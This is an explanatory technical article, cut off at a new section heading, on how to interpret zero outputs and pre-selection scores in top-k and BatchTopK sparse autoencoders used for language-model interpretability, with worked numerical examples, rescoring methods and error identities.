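# Reading pre-top-k activations in top-k sparse autoencoders

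## How a latent comes to output zero

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one list of numbers per token, called the activation vector, which later layers use. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. A single entry rarely means anything by itself. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than the vector has entries, so each feature is a direction across many entries that it shares with other features.

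A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that describes an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, then rebuilds the vector from that description. Each direction belongs to one hidden unit, called a latent. On any one token, nearly all latents output zero. In a top-k SAE, which keeps only the k highest-scoring latents, a zero doesn't necessarily mean that the latent's concept is absent. A latent may output zero because the input gives it no support, or because other latents scored higher. These two cases produce the same output but differ in the scores that the encoder computes before the selection.

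### The encoder's score

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write the SAE in three steps:

z = W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc

a = Act(z)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, z holds one score per latent, a holds the latents' outputs, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The b terms are constant offsets that the SAE learns. Each latent has one row of the encoder matrix W_enc and one column of the decoder matrix W_dec. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes the row as a detector and the column as a direction. When latent i is active, the decoder adds that latent's column, multiplied by aᵢ, to the reconstruction.

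Folding the constants together gives the score, or pre-activation, of a single latent:

zᵢ(x) = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

The dot product wᵢ · x grows with the component of the activation vector x along the encoder row wᵢ. The bias bᵢ sets how large this product must be for the latent's score to be positive. The score is zero on a flat boundary in activation space, positive on one side and negative on the other.

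The function Act turns scores into outputs. The older choice is the ReLU, which passes positive scores unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so that aᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0). Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the outputs, which keeps most latents at zero. A latent in a ReLU SAE outputs zero only when its score is zero or negative.

### Selection by rank

Top-k selection replaces the penalty with a ranking. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014; first posted in 2013) introduced it for images of handwritten digits and toys. The network computes all the scores, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. It has no ReLU, so the selection is the only nonlinear step. Makhzani and Frey found that classifiers did slightly better when the network kept somewhat more units at test time than the k it kept in training.

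Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought the method to large language models and trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. Top-k avoids the old penalty's effect of shrinking every positive output towards zero, including those needed for reconstruction. It also fixes the number of active latents directly through k, whereas a penalty has to be tuned until the average number of active latents per input (L0) is right. They also point out that top-k selection, with the encoder bias removed, amounts to a threshold set separately for each input so that exactly k latents pass. That threshold is the cutoff, the lowest score that survives.

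Implementations differ in where they put the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues select the top k scores first and then apply the ReLU to them. *VASAE* (2026), a method for tying SAE directions to vocabulary words, applies the ReLU before selecting. Both orders give the same output, because each keeps the k highest-scoring latents if at least k scores are positive, keeps only the positive ones otherwise, and leaves the rest at zero. The order still matters for reading the scores, because applying the ReLU first sets every negative score to zero, so the input to the selection no longer shows how far below zero a latent was. Gao and colleagues include a ReLU in their code, although their formula has none. The training curves with and without it were indistinguishable, since the k largest scores are almost always positive at reasonable values of k.

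Some tokens plausibly carry more content than others, and Gao and colleagues list using the same k for every token as a limitation. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead pools the scores of a whole batch. With n inputs in the batch, BatchTopK keeps the n × k highest scores overall, so the average stays at k but the number kept for each input can vary. In one trained SAE, it ranged from a single latent to more than 80, with a cluster of very low counts on the marker that opens each text, where the model has little to represent yet.

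Both rules remain in use in 2026, alongside learned thresholds. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen Team released for seven of its models, selects the top 50 or 100 latents for each input. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with four other public suites. Llama Scope also uses top-k with a ReLU. Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and the paper's own Qwen3-Instruct SAE use JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent and passes the score unchanged when it exceeds that threshold.

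People who train new SAEs have largely moved away from per-input top-k. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens software library, calls plain top-k a legacy architecture and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a practitioner's post on the forum LessWrong, most practitioners choose BatchTopK because JumpReLU is much harder to train. Comparative studies still include plain top-k alongside other varieties. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested 252 SAEs of seven varieties from the public collection SAEBench. Three of the seven select latents by rank: top-k, BatchTopK, and a Matryoshka form of BatchTopK that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

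A suite's label doesn't always show which rule a downloaded SAE applies, so interpreting a zero requires checking the code that produced it. Llama Scope, for example, trained its SAEs with top-k, factored the length of each decoder column into the ranking, and then converted the SAEs to JumpReLU form.

### Routes to zero

Latents usually output zero. The smallest SAEs in Qwen-Scope have 32,768 latents, and with k at 50, at least 32,718 of them output zero on any given token. The average latent is active on about one token in 650.

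This small example, with invented numbers for five latents, two inputs and k = 2, shows the different ways a latent can come to output zero. Per-input top-k keeps the two highest scores on each input, while BatchTopK keeps the four highest of all ten. The last column shows the result of applying a fixed threshold of 0.75, whose origin is explained below.

| Latent | Score on input 1 | Score on input 2 | Active under top-k | Active under BatchTopK | Active above 0.75 |
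|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.1 | −0.2 | input 1 | input 1 | input 1 |
| Q | 2.4 | 0.4 | input 1 | input 1 | input 1 |
| R | 1.9 | −1.5 | neither | input 1 | input 1 |
| S | 0.3 | 1.2 | input 2 | input 2 | input 2 |
| T | −0.8 | 0.9 | input 2 | neither | input 2 |

Latent T scores −0.8 on input 1 and outputs zero there under all of the rules, as it would under a plain ReLU. This is a closed gate, meaning that the score is zero or negative and the latent would output zero even if it were the only one in the dictionary.

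Latent R scores 1.9 on input 1 but outputs zero under per-input top-k, because only two latents can fire and P and Q both score higher. The cutoff on that input is 2.4. On input 2 the cutoff is 0.9, and T fires with a score less than half of R's 1.9. To tell whether a latent with a positive score fires under top-k, a reader therefore also needs the score's rank or its distance from the cutoff.

BatchTopK keeps the four highest of the ten scores in the batch, which are 3.1, 2.4, 1.9 and 1.2, so R now fires on input 1. T has the second-highest score on input 2 but outputs zero, because three of those four scores come from input 1. Whether T fires on input 2 therefore depends on the unrelated text in the same batch, and T would have fired if that text had produced lower scores.

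Zhang and colleagues write Hᵢ⁺ for the set of inputs on which latent i has a positive score and Nᵢ for the set on which it has a positive output. In a ReLU SAE, the two sets are the same. In a top-k SAE, Nᵢ lies inside Hᵢ⁺, and the latent is outranked on the inputs that are in Hᵢ⁺ but not in Nᵢ. Zhang and colleagues call this loss of positive activations to higher-ranked latents rank interference. They describe ReLU as absolute activation, because each latent's state depends only on its own score, and top-k as relative activation. Under top-k, a latent's active region can also break into several separate pieces within its half of the space.

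### Dead latents

Each of these zeros concerns one latent on one input, whereas a dead latent outputs zero on every input in a large sample. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has gone 10 million tokens without firing. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their experiments died, and they cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

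Makhzani and Frey had already described how latents die. At small k, a few units are selected early in training. Only those units receive the training signal, so they improve and keep being selected while the rest stay as they were. To prevent this, Makhzani and Frey started with a large k (100, for the digit images) and lowered it to 15 over the first half of training. Gao and colleagues instead initialize each encoder row parallel to its decoder column and add an auxiliary loss, which trains the highest-scoring dead latents, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the active latents, x − x̂. With both measures, 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead. The Qwen Team used the same auxiliary loss and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs.

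Dead latents still have scores, which is why the auxiliary loss can rank them. A dead latent may have a closed gate on every input, or it may have positive scores that never reach the cutoff, but its outputs are zero in both cases. Because it would output zero whatever the input contained, its zero carries no information about a particular input. A live latent's zero can at least be compared with inputs on which the latent fires. Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample, since a latent for a very rare concept that fires once in 20 million tokens can count as dead in a window of 10 million.

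### The global threshold

BatchTopK is awkward to use after training, because the description of a sentence would depend on whatever else happened to be in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it with a fixed number. They run the trained SAE on a series of batches with the BatchTopK selection switched on, record the smallest positive activation that survives in each batch, and take the average:

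θ = E_X [ min { zᵢⱼ(X) : zᵢⱼ(X) > 0 } ]

Here zᵢⱼ(X) is the activation of latent j on input i of the batch X, after the selection. Once θ is set, a latent outputs its score if the score exceeds θ, and zero otherwise. In the example above, the smallest score kept by the selection is 1.2. If the smallest scores kept in three further batches were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, the average would be 0.75, which is the threshold in the table's last column. At this threshold T fires on input 2 again, and five scores pass instead of the four that BatchTopK kept. A global threshold keeps the number of active latents near its target only on average.

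*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports thresholds between 0.741 and 0.787 across six SAEs. The SAEs trained on batches of 4,096 tokens with k at 32, which leaves room for 131,072 nonzero activations per batch. The thresholds came from separate held-out batches. These SAEs rescale every activation vector to a standard length before encoding it, so the range doesn't indicate where the threshold of a differently scaled SAE should lie.

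Other implementations estimate θ during training. The Overcomplete library from Harvard's Kempner Institute keeps a running threshold, which it applies instead of k in evaluation mode. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) also uses a threshold from training-time statistics for every BatchTopK SAE in the study. SAELens saves a finished BatchTopK SAE as a JumpReLU SAE, so the saved file contains thresholds but no k. The researcher Sam Stevens published code in which the layer acts as a plain ReLU if the stored threshold is still zero, for instance because the layer never trained. Every positive score then counts as active, however high the other latents score.

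The encoder's scores and k determine the BatchTopK threshold θ. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) notes that no gradient acts directly on this threshold, so training does not tune it as it tunes the encoder. The threshold falls as L0 rises, because letting more latents through requires a lower cutoff.

The switch to a global threshold changes what a zero means. Latent i now fires exactly when

wᵢ · x + bᵢ > θ

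and no other latent's score appears in the condition. P and Q could score a hundred on input 1 and R would still fire at 1.9. In Zhang and colleagues' terms the activation has become absolute again, with the flat boundary moved inward by θ. Competition between latents survives in two places only. It shaped the encoder's rows and biases during training, when latents did displace one another, and it set the level of θ. A score of 0.4 under a threshold of 0.75 is still outranked in the sense that it is positive and below the cutoff, but no rival on that input pushed it out. An analyst who explains such a zero by pointing to the latents that did fire on the same token has the mechanism wrong.

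### Which zeros mean that the concept is missing?

We cannot safely infer from a closed gate that the concept is absent, or from a positive score below the cutoff that it is present.

A latent's score adds up contributions from everything in the activation vector, so other content can lower it. Suppose a concept is present and adds 2.0 to its latent's score, while an unrelated feature of strength 8 has a cosine of −0.3 with the latent's encoder row. That feature contributes −2.4. With a bias of zero, the total is −0.4, and the latent outputs zero even though the concept is present. The encoder can also learn to keep a general latent at zero when a more specific latent covers the same input, which is called absorption. The latent may also fit the concept badly, because its score divides inputs with a single flat boundary, and the inputs a person would group under the concept may not all lie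 on the same side.

A latent can also have a positive score when its concept is absent. A dictionary of 32,768 directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions cannot keep them all perpendicular, so a strong feature leaks into the scores of latents whose directions resemble its own. A feature of strength 10 with a cosine of 0.2 to some encoder row adds 2.0 to that latent's score, even if the latent's own concept is not in the text. Another latent, whose concept is weakly present, may score only 1.5 on the same token. Reconstruction training does little to reduce this leakage below the cutoff, because scores there do not affect the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues list the removal of small activations as a benefit of top-k, and in their evaluation it made randomly chosen activating examples more consistent in meaning. That is some reason to think that many weak positive scores are noise, but it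 is little help in judging a particular score just under the cutoff.

The fixed budget also causes errors. If a token's activation contains more than k features that each have a latent, per-input selection sets some of those latents to zero. On a token with little content, it still keeps the k highest-scoring latents, as long as their scores are positive.

Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ranking. Zhang and colleagues define a concept by the set of inputs to which it applies, so we must judge whether an input belongs to that set independently of the latent. A human label or a probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) can provide this judgment. We can call a latent crowded out, meaning outranked on an input where its concept is present, only with such evidence. R, which scored 1.9 on input 1, would count as crowded out if a labeller had found its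 concept in the text. Without that label, the score could be leakage from P and Q.

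## How to read the scores below the cutoff

An analyst can narrow down the meaning of a score below the cutoff, such as latent R's 1.9, by comparing it with other scores, subtracting what the active latents already account for, and checking for the concept with a label or a probe.

### What to record

The first step is to save every latent's score before the code applies a ReLU or a selection. At four bytes each, scores for 32,768 latents take up 131 kilobytes per token, or 131 gigabytes for a million tokens. Storing the activation vectors instead takes less space, and recomputing the scores when needed takes only the encoder's single matrix multiplication.

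The next step is to record four things about the latent's score on each input: its sign, its rank among all latents on that input, its margin (the score minus the cutoff), and its percentile (the share of a large sample of ordinary tokens on which the same latent scores lower). For example, if five latents score 9, 7, 4, 0.5 and −3 on one token and k = 2, the cutoff is 7.

| Latent | Score | Rank | Margin | Output | Smallest k at which it fires |
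|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | −6.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | −3 | 5 | −10 | 0 | never |

Latent 5 has a closed gate, while latents 3 and 4 are outranked. In a real dictionary, scores often lie close together below the cutoff, so a latent with a margin of only −0.2 may still rank hundreds of places below it.

Very small margins mean little. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) ran all their computations for *Llama Scope* in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart. Two scores closer than that can round to the same value, and the code's tie-breaking order then decides which latent fires.

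The percentile shows whether a score is unusual for the latent that produced it. Suppose latent 3 has a large positive bias and scores above 4 on half of all tokens, while latent 4 scores above 0.5 on only one token in a thousand. A score of 0.5 from latent 4 is then more informative than a score of 4 from latent 3, even though it is further below the cutoff.

A second comparison keeps the token fixed and counts how many of a few hundred randomly drawn live latents have positive scores on it. A positive score for the latent under study means little if half of them are also positive, but is worth a closer look if only 3% are. Latents with large biases are positive more often, so a fair control group should fire about as often as the latent under study.

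Zhang and colleagues make this comparison for general latents that don't fire when more specific ones do. They compute the share of tokens with this pattern on which the general latent has a positive score, compare it with the share for a random latent, and then check the general latent's rank. Both steps are necessary because a latent can score far above a typical latent and still be far below the cutoff, as happened in most of their top-k SAEs.

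The analyst can also delete some of the selected latents and rank the rest again. If we delete latent 1 from the example, latent 3 moves into second place and outputs 4. If we delete latents 1 and 2, latents 3 and 4 both fire. Latent 5 outputs zero even when it is the only one left, provided the code includes the ReLU.

Raising k in a trained SAE gives the same information as removing higher-ranked latents. Each latent's score doesn't depend on the others, so neither test changes the scores. Both tests confirm whether a latent is zero because its score isn't positive or because it ranks below the top k, but the score's sign and rank already show this, and neither test adds evidence about the concept. Training a new SAE with a larger k is a different experiment because it changes the encoder.

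### The same token in two batches

Under BatchTopK, the cutoff also depends on the other inputs in the batch, so a margin can be interpreted only alongside the batch that produced it. For example, with k = 1 and two tokens per batch, each batch has two slots. Token B's latents score 3, 2 and 1.

Token B first shares a batch with token A, whose latents score 9, 7 and 4. The two highest of the six scores are 9 and 7, so A's latents fill both slots and B has no active latents. The cutoff is 7, and B's first latent has a margin of −4.

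In the second batch, B appears with token C, whose latents score 1, 0.5 and 0.2. B and its scores are the same as in the first batch. The two highest scores, 3 and 2, both belong to B, so B takes both slots and C has no active latents. The cutoff is 2, and the margin of B's first latent is +1.

With a global threshold of 2.5, B's first latent fires in either batch because it exceeds the threshold by 0.5. B's second latent doesn't fire in either batch. All three of A's latents fire, and none of C's do.

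We assumed a threshold of 2.5. If we estimated it from only these two batches, whose smallest surviving activations are 7 and 2, it would be their average, 4.5, and B's first latent would stay inactive. A threshold estimated from a few unusual batches can therefore keep a latent inactive on every input.

### Scores include what other latents already explain

These scores overlap, which is the most serious problem in reading them. A top-k encoder scores every latent against the same activation vector without first subtracting the part that the strongest latents explain, so the same content can raise several scores at once.

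Let a and b be two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 between them. Each belongs to one latent, whose encoder row and decoder column both equal that direction, and there are no biases. Suppose the activation vector is

x = 10a

Only latent a's concept is present. Latent a scores 10, and latent b scores 10 × 0.5 = 5. With k = 1, the cutoff removes latent b. Its score is still positive and high, possibly the second highest in the dictionary, so it looks crowded out even though its concept is absent.

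Random latents are a weak control for this error because few of them overlap with a as strongly as b does. A stricter control would use latents whose overlap with a is similar to b's.

To expose the leakage, we can subtract the active latent's contribution from x and score b again. Removing 10a leaves the zero vector, on which b scores 0. Now suppose b's concept really is present, with strength 3:

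x = 10a + 3b

Latent a scores 10 + 3 × 0.5 = 11.5, and latent b scores 10 × 0.5 + 3 = 8. Subtracting 11.5a leaves 3b − 1.5a, on which b scores 3 − 0.75 = 2.25. This is positive, as it should be, but lower than the true strength of 3 because part of b's content had raised a's output and was removed by the subtraction.

For strengths α and β and a cosine of c, with a selected first, the two values for latent b are

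original score = β + αc

rescored value = β(1 − c²)

The strength of a's concept drops out of the second line, so the rescored value depends only on b's own strength and the overlap.

Rescoring can also reveal a concept whose latent scored below zero. If the cosine is −0.5 instead, the same x = 10a + 3b gives latent b a score of −5 + 3 = −2, which is negative because of the contribution from a. After the subtraction, b again scores 2.25.

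In a trained SAE, the rescored value of latent i is

zᵢ′ = zᵢ − Σⱼ aⱼ (wᵢ · dⱼ)

where the sum runs over the active latents, aⱼ is the output of latent j and dⱼ is its decoder column. Each term is the part of latent i's score that comes from latent j's contribution to the reconstruction. Listing the largest terms shows which active latents could be responsible for a suspicious score.

The formula multiplies an encoder row by a decoder column, and in a trained SAE a latent's encoder row and decoder column can point in different directions. In the example, the encoder could use the row (b − 0.5a) / 0.75 for latent b. That row gives 0 on a and 1 on b, so the leakage disappears even though the decoder directions still overlap.

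An encoder can't eliminate leakage between all pairs of latents when the SAE has more latents than the activation vector has entries. That would require the matrix of products wᵢ · dⱼ to be the identity, whose rank would exceed the vector's dimension. How much leakage reaches a given latent can be computed from the weights.

A concept can be present even when its latent's rescored value is near zero. Suppose latents a and b have perpendicular unit vectors as their directions, x = 5a + 5b, and a third latent has the direction (a + b)/√2. Latents a and b each score 5, while the third scores 7.07. With k = 1, only the third latent fires, and subtracting its contribution leaves nothing. Both a and b then have a rescored value of 0, although both concepts are present. A specific latent that absorbs a general one can produce the same pattern.

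Biases can also make rescored values too low. If a latent's neighbours usually add 2 to its score, training may give it a bias of −2 to compensate. Rescoring removes the neighbours' contribution but leaves the bias. The encoder wasn't trained on inputs with the neighbours' contributions subtracted, either. It is therefore safer to compare a rescored value with those of control latents after the same subtraction than to treat zero as an exact boundary.

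### Selecting latents one at a time

Matching pursuit, a method from signal processing, builds this subtraction into the selection. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) use it as the encoder of an SAE in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. The encoder starts with a residual, the activation vector minus a constant offset. It takes the dot product of the residual with every decoder direction, with no separate encoder matrix. It selects the latent with the highest result and uses that result as the latent's output. It then subtracts the latent's contribution from the residual and repeats for a set number of steps.

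For x = 10a + 3b, where a and b have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the methods give different answers even when each can use two latents. The one-shot row is for an encoder whose rows equal the decoder directions.

| Method | Output of a | Output of b | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| One-shot top-k, k = 2 | 11.5 | 8 | 34.75 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 11.5 | 2.25 | 1.69 |
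| Orthogonal matching pursuit, two steps | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Orthogonal matching pursuit recovers both strengths exactly because it refits all the selected latents after every step, which plain matching pursuit does not do. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion paper, proves that plain matching pursuit leaves a residual perpendicular to the latent just selected, but the proof does not cover earlier selections. In the example, the residual after the second step is 0.75b − 1.5a, which is perpendicular to b but no longer to a. In trained SAEs, though, the residuals were often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier selections.

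According to Costa and colleagues, theory guarantees that one-shot scoring, which scores all latents in a single pass, recovers the right latents only when the largest overlap between any two directions is small. They compared one-shot SAEs with a matching pursuit SAE on images of handwritten digits, using 1,000 latents with 10 active per image. The matching pursuit SAE learned a dictionary with more overlap, but the latents it selected together for an image overlapped less.

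The top-k SAE had the least overlap of all the dictionaries compared. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that a cosine of 0.5 may be uncommon in such an SAE. But the comparison used digits, which are far simpler than language-model activations, so the overlaps in the SAE at hand still need checking.

Leakage also limits what we can learn from how the reconstruction changes as k increases. On x = 10a, going from k = 1 to k = 2 adds 5b to the reconstruction and raises the squared error from 0 to 25. On x = 10a + 3b, adding b at its raw score of 8 also makes the reconstruction worse, even though b's concept is present. For a decoder column of length 1, adding a latent reduces the error only if the residual's dot product with that column is more than half the latent's output. In the second example, the dot product is 2.25 and half the output is 4.

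A worse reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the concept is missing. *From Flat to Hierarchical* notes that SAEs with a fixed k often degrade when the number of active latents changes after training. In contrast, extra steps of matching pursuit never increase the error.

*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) cites results in which sequential selection by matching pursuit improved reconstruction on language-model activations but did not improve absorption or sparse probing (using a few latents to detect a concept). Matching pursuit also needs k encoder passes, one after another. These results support using rescoring to find leakage in a particular score, but not treating the rescored value as a measurement of the concept.

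### Comparing the scores of different latents

Even without leakage, a higher score need not mean a better match. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues separate a top-k score into its parts:

zᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ · ‖x − b_pre‖ · cos φᵢ + b_enc,i

Here φᵢ is the angle between the encoder row and the centred activation vector, and the double bars denote length. Only the cosine measures how well the input matches the latent's row, so a latent with a long row or a large bias can score higher than one that matches better.

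If a centred activation vector has length 10, a latent with an encoder row of length 1, a cosine of 0.6 with the vector and no bias scores 6. Another latent with a row of length 2, a cosine of 0.3 and a bias of 1 scores 7, so it ranks higher even though its cosine is half as large.

When the decoder columns have length 1, a latent's output is the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, so top-k selects the largest contributions. Selecting latents this way isn't necessarily a fault in the SAE, but for an analyst who wants to know which concept has the strongest support, the percentile is usually a better guide than the raw score.

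Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues designed an SAE that removes much of the difference. It scores each latent with a direction of length 1 and has no free per-latent bias. It outperformed existing SAEs on SAEBench, but its gains on a second probing benchmark were marginal. It also applies a learned transformation to the activations before scoring them, so the results do not show how much the equal lengths contributed.

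Decoder columns of unequal length cause a further mismatch, because the raw score no longer equals the size of the latent's contribution. Llama Scope (He et al., 2024) let column lengths vary during training, which avoided resetting every column to length 1 after each batch. To compensate, it ranked each latent by its positive score multiplied by its column length. A latent with a score of 4 and a column of length 0.5 counts as 2 in that ranking, below a latent with a score of 3 and a column of length 1.

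After training, they divided each column by its length and multiplied the encoder row and bias by that length. The first latent's score becomes 2, and the raw scores follow the order used in training. Anyone reading scores from a checkpoint saved before this conversion has to multiply each score by its column length first, or the ranks will be wrong.

The remaining factor, ‖x − b_pre‖, is the same for every latent on a given token. It matters when we compare scores across tokens, as we do with BatchTopK, a global threshold or the percentile. If the centred vector is ten times as long, the part of each score that doesn't come from the bias is ten times as large.

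Some tokens have extremely long activation vectors because a few entries take on huge values, known as massive activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured which SAE latents are active on these tokens but not how high the latents score, so their results are not direct evidence of inflated scores.

Delisle and Tan studied how latents fill the k slots in the affected models, where most of the variation in the activations lies along one dominant direction. They trained top-k SAEs with k = 64 and counted the active latents whose decoder columns had a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with that direction. This threshold is loose, but in GPT-2 it is still about eight times the average squared cosine between random directions.

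| Model | Share of tokens with a large norm | Aligned latents among the 64 active, large-norm tokens | Aligned latents among the 64 active, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 63.1 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.9% | 62.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.9% | 63.2 | 26.9 |

On the large-norm tokens, nearly every slot goes to latents that help rebuild the same direction. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations without that direction and added it back to the output. The mean squared error in all other directions fell from 247 to 106 on GPT-2's large-norm tokens, and from about 21,000 to 2,500 in Qwen-2.5-7B. This fits the view that the dominant direction had been taking slots from latents for other content. A latent may therefore fall below the cutoff on one of these tokens because many latents for that one direction rank above it.

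The existing evidence doesn't favour a general rule that long vectors take slots from other tokens under BatchTopK, the way token A took them from token B. Massive activations often occur at the start of a text, yet Bussmann and colleagues found very few active latents on the opening marker.

Tokens with extreme norms need separate treatment, both in the percentiles and in the control comparisons. Leaving out the first position is enough in some models, such as GPT-2, where it cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 4%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%, so the analyst has to filter by norm instead. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on the Qwen-Scope SAEs. The Qwen Team had removed extreme activations from those SAEs' training data, so the encoders' scores on such tokens are extrapolations.

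### Checking for the concept itself

The last step is to check whether the concept is present without relying on the latent. A label shows whether the concept applies to the text, whereas a probe shows whether a simple classifier can read it from the activation vector.

Zhang and colleagues studied spelling in Gemma-2-2B. Their concepts were the 26 possible first letters of tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the labels came directly from the text. A probe trained on the model's activations identified the first letter of held-out tokens with an accuracy of 0.958.

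The two kinds of evidence sometimes disagreed. Many letters had a latent that fired on all but about 3% of their tokens, and the missed tokens were mostly non-English words. The probe's median accuracy was 0.97 on the tokens where the latent fired and 0.36 on the ones it missed. The label was correct for the missed words, but the model represented their first letter only weakly, so the selection does not explain these zeros.

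A probe's output is also a linear score, and it can respond to a correlated concept just as a latent can. If the probe is meant to test whether b's concept is present alongside a's, its negative examples should include inputs that contain a's concept but not b's. Otherwise the probe may learn to detect a's concept, and its agreement with latent b's score would not be evidence that b's concept is present.

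Rare concepts require more care because most of the tokens a probe flags can be false positives. If a concept occurs on 1% of tokens, and a probe detects 95% of those cases but also flags 5% of the other tokens, only 16% of the flagged tokens contain the concept. Before calling a latent crowded out on particular tokens, someone should check that the concept is present by reading those tokens or labeling them in another way.

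### What each combination allows us to conclude

The table applies to a live latent that outputs zero. A rescored value counts as positive only if it clearly exceeds the values of control latents after the same subtraction. With a global threshold, lowering the threshold replaces increasing k. "Present" and "absent" mean that the label and the probe agree, or that only one is available and the analyst has good reason to trust it.

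| Sign of score | Rank | Rescored value | Label or probe | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative | Any | Not positive | Absent | Closed gate. The zero agrees with the concept's absence. |
| Zero or negative | Any | Positive | Present | Closed gate, because the content of active latents lowers the score. Raising k would not help. |
| Zero or negative | Any | Not positive | Present | Closed gate. The latent fits the concept badly, or another latent carries it (possible absorption). |
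| Positive | Just below the cutoff | Positive | Present | Crowded out. A slightly larger k would let the latent fire. |
| Positive | Far below the cutoff | Positive | Present | Crowded out, but only a much larger k would let the latent fire. |
| Positive | Below the cutoff | Near zero | Present | Crowded out, but active latents already account for the score (possible absorption). |
| Positive | Below the cutoff | Near zero | Absent | Outranked. The score is leakage from active latents. |
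| Positive | Below the cutoff | Positive | Absent | Outranked. The latent responds to some other content, which the active latents do not explain. |
| Positive | Below the cutoff | Any | Not checked | Outranked. Whether the concept is present remains open. |
| Any | Any | Any | Label present, probe absent | The text contains the concept, but the probe cannot read it from the activation. The zero is no evidence of a selection error. |

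## What theory says about competition between latents

A score and a label settle one input at a time. To judge what the selection does to a latent overall, we have to count all the inputs it removes, both those that contain the concept and those that don't. Zhang and colleagues do this by comparing sets. Let C be the set of inputs that contain the concept. For one latent in a top-k SAE, let

P = the inputs on which its score is positive

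Q = the inputs on which it fires

I = P \ Q, the inputs that are in P but not in Q

P and Q are the earlier sets Hᵢ⁺ and Nᵢ, and I is the rank-interference region. P is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A ReLU latent fires on all of P, while a top-k latent fires only on the part of P where fewer than k other latents have higher pre-activations.

### What the rivals remove

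A region can go wrong in two ways. It can miss inputs that contain the concept, and it can include inputs that don't. Its error is the total mass of both, where mass means the share of inputs or, in a finite sample, simply their number:

error(P) = mass(C \ P) + mass(P \ C)

Going from P to Q removes the inputs in I and adds none. If a removed input contains the concept, a correct detection becomes a miss and the error rises by one. If it doesn't, a false alarm disappears and the error falls by one. Therefore

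error(Q) = error(P) + mass(C ∩ I) − mass((P \ C) ∩ I)

The first correction, C ∩ I, is the set of inputs on which the latent is crowded out. The second is the set of inputs on which the score is positive even though the concept is absent, for instance because of leakage from another latent.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs contain the concept. The latent's score is positive on 180 inputs, 90 of which contain the concept. Among those 180, higher-scoring latents keep it out of the top k on 30 inputs with the concept and 70 without it.

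| | Score is positive (P) | Latent fires (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the concept | 90 | 60 |
| Inputs without the concept | 90 | 20 |
| Concept inputs missed | 10 | 40 |
| Total errors | 100 | 60 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The identity gives the same total, 100 + 30 − 70 = 60. Recall (the share of concept inputs that the region contains) falls by a third, while precision (the share of inputs in the region that contain the concept) rises by half. F1, which combines the two, barely changes.

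The selection lowers the total error whenever more than half of the inputs it removes lack the concept. This condition is very easy to meet when the concept is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 inputs contain the concept, and the latent has a positive score on those 10 and on 90 others, P makes 90 errors. A dead latent would make only 10 errors, even though it misses every instance of the concept.

F1 avoids this, because a latent that never fires has an F1 of zero. Zhang and colleagues relate the two measures:

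F1 = 1 − error / (mass(C) + mass(region))

F1's denominator shrinks along with the region, so the number of errors and F1 can both fall. If rivals had removed 40 true inputs and 75 false ones in the first example, errors would have dropped from 100 to 65 and F1 from 0.64 to 0.61. Reporting precision and recall separately is safer than relying on either the error count or F1.

Leaving out the last term of the identity gives an upper bound:

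error(Q) ≤ error(P) + mass(C ∩ I)

A guarantee about the positive-score region therefore carries over to the firing region if competing latents outrank the latent on only a few concept inputs. The bound can be loose. In the example, it allows 130 errors, more than twice the actual number.

The identity also holds for several latents read together. Zhang and colleagues call such a group a unit and count it as active only when all of its latents fire. P is then the set of inputs on which all of the unit's latents have positive scores, and I is the part of P where top-k leaves out at least one of them. A unit of more than k latents is never active under top-k, however high their scores are.

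### A region with a gap

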